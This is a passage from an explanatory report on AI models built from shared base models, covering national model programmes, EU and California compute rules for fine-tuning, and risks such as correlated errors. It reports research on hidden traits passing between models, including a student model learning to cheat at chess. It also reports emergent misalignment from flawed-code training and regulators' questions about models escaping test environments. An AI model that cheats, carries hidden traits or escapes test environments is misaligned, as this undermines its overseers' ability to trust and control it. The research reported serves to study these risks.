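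Safety is another possible reason to restrict access. A developer can monitor a closed model and stop serving someone who misuses it, but it can do neither once others have downloaded the weights. OpenAI gave safety reasons for withholding Astra from Cursor, but three months later it offered Cursor the model with stronger protections. Those protections may have solved the problem, or commercial interests may have outweighed it.

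### South Korea's contest for a national base model

Governments care less about profit than companies do, and more about not depending on foreign suppliers. South Korea has gone furthest in making that concern a technical rule. In 2025 its science ministry selected five teams to build national base models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. The government planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) on chips, data and researchers, and to eliminate teams in successive rounds.

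The final training run for the illustrative base model with 32 billion active parameters would cost about $6.5 million, or $53 million including research at Z.ai's ratio. The Korean budget would cover about seven such programmes, but it is much less than the largest American companies spend.

The ministry required the teams to train from scratch. A model had to start from random weights, and the team had to be able to trace its training from there. Training logs can show this quite clearly. A model with random weights gives roughly equal probability to every token, so its loss begins near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 100,000 possible tokens, that is

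$$\ln(100{,}000) \approx 11.5$$

A model that begins with another model's weights and vocabulary already predicts text well, so its training loss starts far lower than it would from random weights. A team could forge a training log, but forging a series of saved intermediate models that lead from random weights to the final one would be much harder.

The rule led to a public dispute at the start of 2026. The head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Z.ai. He cited a 96.8% similarity between the two models' normalisation layers, each of which uses a list of scaling factors to rescale the values passing through the network.

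That percentage sounds damning, but it is weak evidence. The measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Scaling factors normally start at 1 and stay positive during training, so any two such lists point in broadly the same direction. If two unrelated lists each have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their expected similarity is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

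This equals 96.8% when $s$ is 18% of $m$, so two models trained entirely separately could easily reach that score. Most of a network's weights start at random values on both sides of zero, and two unrelated models should have a similarity close to zero in those weights. A score of 96.8% there would have been very strong evidence of copying.

Upstage answered the charge by showing its training logs and intermediate models at a public session, and its accuser apologised. The case is a good argument for requiring such records, because without them Upstage would have had to rely on a statistical argument that few officials or journalists could check.

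Naver's case was harder because it had openly used a foreign component. Its model interpreted images with an encoder, a smaller network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process, and Naver took that encoder, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, which it judged not to have met the independence requirement, and it also eliminated NC AI. The next month it gave one of the vacant places to a smaller company, Motif Technologies. SK Telecom stayed in and later built the much larger A.X K2.

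Reusing an existing encoder was a sensible way for Naver to save compute. Recognising objects in a photograph has little to do with the Korean language, so training a Korean encoder would have repeated work that others had already done. Naver could also keep its copy of the encoder indefinitely. But the ministry was paying for the ability to build every part of a model in Korea, and borrowing a part doesn't demonstrate that ability. Whether the ability is worth the duplicated compute depends on how likely foreign developers are to stop publishing good components.

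Random initialisation is also a narrow test of independence. A team could pass it by training its own weights from scratch, yet copy a published Chinese network design, train on text generated by an American model and run everything on Nvidia chips. Open weights already provide a model that no foreign company can withdraw, so the test adds little if that is the aim. It is more useful if the aim is to have people who know how to train the next model, because a team has to train one itself to pass.

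### Singapore's change of course

AI Singapore, a government-backed organisation, first trained its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. It later switched to adapting foreign open models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

Adapting an existing model requires little spending on compute. Continued pretraining of a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of regional text takes $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. At the prices used for the Korean comparison, that is about \$43,000 of chip time, or 1/150 of the cost of pretraining the illustrative base. The \$43,000 is an estimate for a typical run, not a figure from Singapore's accounts. Collecting good text in Burmese or Khmer and paying the researchers would cost far more than the chip time.

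The gain in performance is harder to compare because the projects had different aims. The Korean teams wanted strong general models, whereas SEA-LION is meant to serve languages that large developers neglect, so a ranking on any one test would favour one of the two aims. A small country that adapts a base model gets general abilities it could hardly afford to train itself, and it also benefits when a foreign developer releases a better base model.

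Singapore has less control than South Korea over its models' initial training, but perhaps not much less over how they behave. In its own test, Thomson Reuters found that further training made Qwen3.5 far more politically neutral. A government could try the same method to change a model's answers about its country's history or borders. It still couldn't inspect most of the original training data, and good results on the questions it tested wouldn't rule out problems on others. South Korea's teams can examine and change their own data if they kept good records and can afford to train again.

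Singapore also relies on foreign developers to keep releasing open models under acceptable terms. It has reduced the risk from this reliance by using base models from three companies in two countries. South Korea has paid to reduce it further, but its teams must now keep pace with new foreign models, which means paying for pretraining repeatedly. A government that stopped after one generation would own a model that soon fell behind, although it would keep some of the researchers who had learned to build it.

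## How AI laws count fine-tuning compute

South Korea's ministry had to decide whether a model was a team's own work. Similarly, when one company pretrains a base model and another adapts it, AI laws have to specify who is responsible for the result. The EU and California both use training compute to help determine this, but they count it differently.

### Why laws use compute

Legislators mainly want to reach models with broad or dangerous abilities, but these are hard to define and test, and training compute is easier to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines a model's size and its amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know the number before training starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Commission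 admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The EU has two main thresholds for training compute. Above $10^{23}$ FLOP, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider (the company legally responsible for it) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

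Training separate specialist models can avoid duties that come with a shared base. The illustrative base with 32 billion active parameters, at $2.88 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, is between the two thresholds. The separate 7-billion-parameter models, at $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each, are just below the lower one. Ten of them would take $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP together, but the threshold applies to each model individually. Narrow models can also stay outside these rules at much higher compute. The Commission's examples include models for chess, weather and speech transcription, each trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP.

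### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses

$$A > \frac{B}{3}$$

where $A$ is the compute for the modification and $B$ the compute used to train the original model.

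The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number of FLOP would be stricter for anyone who modifies a large one. With the $6ND$ rule, model size cancels out, and the modifier exceeds the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, whatever the model's size.

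The percentage still depends on how much data the base model was trained on. Suppose a company trains a 7-billion-parameter model on another 1.5 trillion tokens. If the original developer used 4 trillion tokens, the modification takes 37.5% as much compute as the original training and exceeds the threshold. If the developer used 15 trillion, the same modification takes only 10% and falls below it.

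Many developers don't publish their compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant fixed threshold, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a base with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for other general-purpose models. This is usually much stricter than using a third of the base's actual compute. For the illustrative base, a third of actual compute is $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, 29 times the substitute. So a modifier has good reason to ask the developer for the compute figure, or at least for the number of parameters and training tokens.

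A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier when the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, since the original provider can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

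These rules don't apply to an original provider that keeps training its own model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pretraining run, and it treats all later work by that provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), stresses that such work never creates a new model. If OpenAI did build o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base, as Kourabi and Patel claim, they would all seem to count as one model, although another company that did the same training would probably have become a provider.

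The original provider's later compute still counts towards the $10^{25}$ threshold, so the provider can take on systemic-risk duties after a model's release. But reusing an old base can also give the provider more time, because models released before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027, and this later deadline applies to the model's whole life. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that an outside company that significantly changes one of these older models seems to be subject to the rules already.

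### What goes into the count

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. It uses a broader cumulative count to decide whether a model has systemic risk, and for models that have it.

| Compute | Included in the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Training that produced inherited weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | Yes |
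| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

This count therefore includes the base's training compute when a company fine-tunes the base, but not when it distils from it. Suppose the illustrative base generates 13 million answers of 1,000 tokens each to train a student model. Generating them takes $8.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, about 1/3,500 of the compute used to train the base. The student may acquire much of the base's ability, but the count includes almost none of the compute that produced that ability.

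Developers can choose how to estimate compute, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%, which is a generous margin for a model near a threshold.

### An example based on Composer 2

Based on the shares of compute that Cursor reported, turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5 did. That ratio is about nine times the one-third threshold, regardless of the absolute amounts of compute.

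The table's comparison of the total with $10^{25}$ FLOP rests on further assumptions: that Cursor's shares refer to FLOP, that they include all of the base's training, and that the base's compute is $6ND$. The Commission gives this formula only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so $N$ is again its 32 billion active parameters. The table shows results for three possible amounts of pretraining data.

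| Assumed pretraining tokens | Base (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Adaptation (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 15 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ | $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 30 trillion | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |

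The total passes $10^{25}$ FLOP if the base was trained on more than about 13 trillion tokens. In all three rows the base is below $10^{25}$ FLOP, so adaptation can turn a model that is not presumed to have systemic risk into one that is.

The comparison with the one-third line is more robust than the total. If Cursor's shares referred to chip time, the earlier estimates would put adaptation at 1.3 or 0.4 times the base's FLOP, which is 3.9 or 1.2 times the line. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would then fall below $10^{25}$ in both cases. The shares may also include work that the Commission leaves out, such as training reward models. For a base without systemic risk, it is unclear whether generating reinforcement learning attempts contributes "directly" to updating the weights. If all of Cursor's training were reinforcement learning and generation didn't count, adaptation would fall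 from 3 to 2.25 times the base's FLOP.

This arithmetic can't establish Cursor's legal position, which also depends on Cursor's actual compute records, how it offers the model in the EU, its agreement with Moonshot, and whether the training significantly changed the model in the Commission's sense.

In July 2025, eight months before Composer 2 came out, the Commission wrote that few modifications might currently meet the criterion, which it called "primarily forward-looking".

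### Revisions and enforcement since August 2026

The one-third rule doesn't appear to have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the European Commission's own page dates them to 18 July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a later FAQ from the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, says responsibility depends on how much the model was modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

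The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that it sent the first formal requests on 29 August, though Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. Some requests concerned safety and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments, according to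 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). None of these reports mentions a dispute over whether a modifier had become a provider, so the one-third rule seems to be untested.

### California's cumulative count

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Covered developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025).

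California's absolute total and the EU's ratio can give opposite results. Suppose one company trains a base model with $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and another adapts it with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. The total is $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, above California's threshold, but the adaptation is only 31% of the base, below the EU's one-third threshold. In the Composer 2 table, every total is far below California's threshold, but the adaptation is well above the EU's.

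A cumulative count also needs a rule for assigning compute to developers. If everyone who modified a model inherited its full total, a hospital that fine-tuned a $10^{26}$-FLOP base on 20,000 letters would count as a frontier developer. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, describes a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model or initiated its training, which hardly fits the hospital. The company that added $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP is a harder case. It qualifies if inherited compute counts, but if a developer must have used $10^{26}$ operations itself, neither company in the example does. Some duties also apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small developer can become subject to them when a large company buys it.

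A distilled student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights, so this kind of total includes the teacher's compute only if the law mentions distillation separately.

A developer can't assume that California's way of counting compute applies under New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315, which are separate statutes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's bill as proposed also covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's foreseeable risk.

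### Incentives around the thresholds

A company can stay just below a threshold to avoid its duties, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the duties cost compared with the training. At the chip prices used earlier, crossing the one-third line for the illustrative base costs about $2.2 million. A company that spends that much on training is unlikely to give up useful training to avoid some documentation. For a base of $10^{23}$ FLOP, however, crossing the line costs only about $75,000, so the paperwork could affect the company's decision. The duties for systemic risk are a stronger reason to stay below a threshold at any budget.

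Companies could also split the training into rounds or divide it among themselves. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission hasn't specified whether successive modifications add up, and it advises modifiers to track them in case they do. Four rounds of training at 10% of the base model's compute would each fall below the one-third threshold but total 40%. Three companies in a row could each add a third of the base model's compute, doubling the total without any of them crossing the threshold. Hiring a contractor doesn't have the same effect, because work done on the original provider's behalf counts as the provider's own.

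The rules also create opposing incentives in the choice of base. A company that plans to use $10^{24}$ FLOP for adaptation would exceed a third of the illustrative base's compute, but not a third of the compute of a similar base trained on twice as much data. Choosing the base with more compute would therefore keep the company from becoming a provider, but would leave less room for its own training if it wants to stay below $10^{25}$ FLOP in total. These are inferences from the rules, and companies may choose their bases on quality and price alone.

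### Large changes from little training

The main objection to the one-third rule is that far less training can change a model greatly. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took 1.8% of the pretraining compute, about one-eighteenth of the threshold. Thomson Reuters made Qwen3.5 far more politically neutral, and the project's final training run cost about a fifth of what crossing the threshold would cost for the illustrative base model. Small fine-tunes can also weaken a model's safeguards.

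Orrick adds that the rules leave a gap when fine-tuning falls below the compute threshold. Fine-tuning can change a model's biases and risks, but the modifier has no duty to document the changes or tell the original provider. Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving the original provider responsible, except perhaps when the modifier sells the model under its own name. It therefore advises providers to include reporting duties, audit rights and limits on fine-tuning in their contracts. These terms would give providers more control over the companies that adapt their models. They work less well for open weights, because a provider that restricts its licence can lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models.

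The European Commission deliberately chose one-third, which its FAQ calls a "high threshold" that will spare most fine-tuning. Many European businesses modify existing models rather than build their own, and a spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that those making small changes shouldn't be "unduly burdened". A 1% threshold would have covered InstructGPT if an outside company had made it, but it would also cover a great deal of harmless continued pretraining and still miss a fine-tuning run as small as the hospital's. No compute threshold can separate a harmless change from a dangerous one of the same size, so catching small but dangerous modifications requires testing the modified model.

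## Common failures and oversight when models share a base

A shared base can spread the cost of testing as well as the cost of training. Suppose thorough safety tests of a base cost 100, and checking that an adaptation hasn't undone the results costs 10. Ten tools on one base then need 200 of testing, while ten separate models that each needed the full tests would cost 1,000. (Narrow models may need less, since a referral sorter can't give a patient dangerous advice.)

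The disadvantage of a shared base is that all ten tools can inherit the same flaw. If every base has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that adaptation doesn't remove, the hospital should expect an average of 0.5 broken tools out of ten with either approach. With ten independent models, there is a 40% chance that at least one is broken, but almost no chance that all ten are. With a shared base, there is a 5% chance that all ten are broken. If the developer spends the money saved by sharing a base on more testing, and this cuts the chance of a flaw to 1%, the expected number of broken tools falls to 0.1. The hospital might still prefer separate models if it can work around one broken tool but not ten.

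### How a more accurate algorithm can make decisions worse

A shared model can do harm even when it has no hidden flaw. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for firms that hire from the same pool of candidates.

In a simpler example, two hospitals each want to hire one nurse from the same three applicants, only one of whom is good. The hospitals choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available. Each hospital's own recruiters rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, and the two teams make their mistakes independently. A shared model ranks the good applicant first more often, with rates of 70%, 15% and 15%, but it gives both hospitals the same list.

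| Rankings used | Chance that each hospital hires the good nurse | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 44% | 88% |
| One uses the model, the other its recruiters | 50.5% with the model, 40.5% with recruiters | 91% |
| Both use the model | 42.5% | 85% |

If both hospitals use the model, they hire its top two applicants and miss the good one whenever the model ranks her last, which happens 15% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first hospital misses her 40% of the time, but the second then has a 70% chance of hiring her, so both miss her only 12% of the time. But each hospital is better off with the model whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with a lower chance of hiring her than when both used recruiters.

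Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Then, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better in total if both used recruiters. Some standard models of ranking errors always meet these conditions. Under another, the Plackett-Luce model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

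The losses in the numerical examples are small. In one, total value falls by about 4%, and in another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The problem also disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. In the nurse example, the shared model does better than the two teams of recruiters if it ranks the good applicant last less than 12% of the time.

Later work has mostly made the problem look less serious. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) caps the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk, but leaves the question open for Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model. Raghavan himself is now fairly unconcerned about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without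 one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

They accept that several equally good algorithms contain more information than one. But a single system could combine their rankings and do at least as well as separate employers each using one algorithm. They are unsure whether this is practical, since somebody would still have to build the different algorithms.

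The hiring result applies only when decision-makers, such as employers or lenders, compete for the same limited pool. It doesn't apply to the hospital's leaflets, because a good translation at one hospital doesn't leave fewer for others.

### Many narrow services or one general system

Researchers already disagreed about whether AI would consist of separate narrow systems before most companies began adapting shared base models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could become very capable as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, without anyone building a single agent with broad goals of its own. Services could compete and check one another's work, and he expected any collusion between them to be fragile.

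In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agreed with Drexler that narrow services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built one system that could do nearly everything. But he expected the unified system to outcompete the services eventually. Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. Training a whole system together also tended to beat designs where people specified each part's role. And people use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so training those abilities separately into every service would be wasteful.

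Ngo also argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system. A system that combined weak services would need a broad understanding of the world and might itself be dangerous.

Shared bases support Ngo's point about efficiency, because pretraining supplies the common abilities once. But they don't settle the argument about agents, since a company can adapt a general base into a product that only assigns billing codes. Drexler allowed for this in his report, arguing that a service could have broad knowledge but a narrow task, and that specialised modules could train on overlapping domains.

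A shared base is a bigger problem for Drexler's checks. If the hospital's billing tool and its auditing tool both misread the same abbreviation, the audit will miss the mistake. Buying the auditing tool from another developer should help, but how much depends on how different the two developers' models are.

### Correlated errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because two good models will often agree simply by being right.

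| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matching wrong answers | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

If the hospital ran two models and had staff review every case where the models disagreed, the review would catch 40% of the cases that both get wrong, based on the average rate at which models in Helm give the same wrong answer. It would catch 67% if the models chose wrong answers at random. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time, so comparing them would catch 3% of those cases.

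Common origin explains only part of the agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared developer added 6.6. Models of average accuracy that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more. Models therefore seem to become more alike in their mistakes as they improve, even when different companies train them.

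Separately trained models could make the same errors because they often learn from much the same web pages, use similar network designs and sometimes train on each other's outputs. But some of the agreement may come from the test questions, since certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong in the same way. The architecture variable also can't separate the effect of inherited weights from that of a similar design. The results cover general language models, so a narrow model trained from scratch on different data might share fewer of its errors with them.

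Correlated errors also affect tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was larger for models from the same developer or family as the judge. A developer that uses its base model to grade products adapted from it may therefore get scores that are too high.

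### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared base can also let one model affect another through training data that looks harmless, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output containing more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student's answer is often cats.

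*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original study found a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues theorize that when a teacher and student start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's. The student can then acquire the preference even if the teacher's outputs have nothing to do with animals.

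Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more consequential traits could pass in the same way, using a teacher and student from the same base. They trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when the add-ons covered only the attention layers. A control student trained on the unmodified base's answers scored 26.6%. In another test, the teacher cheated at a chess game it couldn't win honestly. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

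The effect is fragile, though. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves raised the rate at which a Qwen student named wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. The rate was only 12.9% without the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect also depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on and vanished under full fine-tuning, so Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA. That is probably too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect with full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters.

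Tang and colleagues also found that a common base isn't strictly necessary for a preference to transfer. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen in both directions and concluded that nothing transferred. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues' much larger set of runs could detect effects too small or rare to show up in six comparisons.

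Another kind of distillation may remove most of the protection that a different base gives. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Students with a different base from the teacher's then acquired the preference about as well as students with the same base. A developer can use this method to distill from its own models, but a company that can buy only finished text from a closed model can't.

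Deployers therefore can't rely only on reading or filtering the training data. A shared base may also make inspection easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify acquired traits from a student's LoRA add-on by comparing it with directions that represent words in the base model. An inspector could prepare those directions once and use them for every add-on to that base.

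### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause problems that weren't apparent in the base model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing code with undisclosed security flaws, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is much worse on some questions than on others. They varied the training schedule to look for a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong examples. The model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which answers would be bad afterwards, so testers might be able to use it to decide where to look first.

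These findings weaken the case for testing a base once and trusting everything built on it. If every adaptation needed the full safety tests, testing ten tools on one base would total 1,100 in the earlier example, slightly more than for ten separate models. The hospital's fine-tuning on corrected summaries is much less worrying than training on deliberately flawed code, so a lighter check may be reasonable there.

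### Whether a second base is worth paying for

Suppose the hospital's billing model gets 5% of 100,000 letters wrong. The hospital adds a second model from an unrelated base, also wrong 5% of the time, and staff review every disagreement. If the second model also gets half of the first model's 5,000 miscoded letters wrong, and gives the same wrong code in 60% of those cases, 1,500 errors go undetected. Staff would review 6,000 letters to catch the other 3,500. If a missed error costs \$20 and a review costs \$3, the hospital saves \$70,000 and spends \$18,000, which leaves \$52,000 to pay for the second model.

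That could easily be worthwhile, but the hospital could get the same result, without any reviews, from one better model that was wrong only 1.5% of the time. Greater accuracy also helped in Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market. Employers hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did. They did worst when all used the same randomly chosen model. So a second base seems most useful when it is about as accurate as the first and errors are serious.

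Some of the benefit of diversity also goes to other organisations. In the nurse example, if both hospitals use the shared model and one returns to its own recruiters, that hospital's chance of hiring the good nurse falls by 2 percentage points while its rival's rises by 8. A hospital has little reason to accept a loss that mainly helps its rival. A regulator might still want hospitals to use different tools, especially if it feared that every hospital's tools could fail on the same day.

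There seems to be no public evidence of a company paying extra for a second base mainly to avoid shared errors. Cursor and Thomson Reuters have both used several bases, but quality, price and access are enough to explain their choices. The closest example is in research, where Kim and colleagues note that many papers use a different model as the judge to keep a model from favouring its own answers.

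People may be a better independent check than another language model. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different language models' answers resembled each other much more than different people's did. Billing is a different kind of task, but the hospital could cheaply test whether the same is true there by having staff code a random sample of letters without seeing either model's answer.
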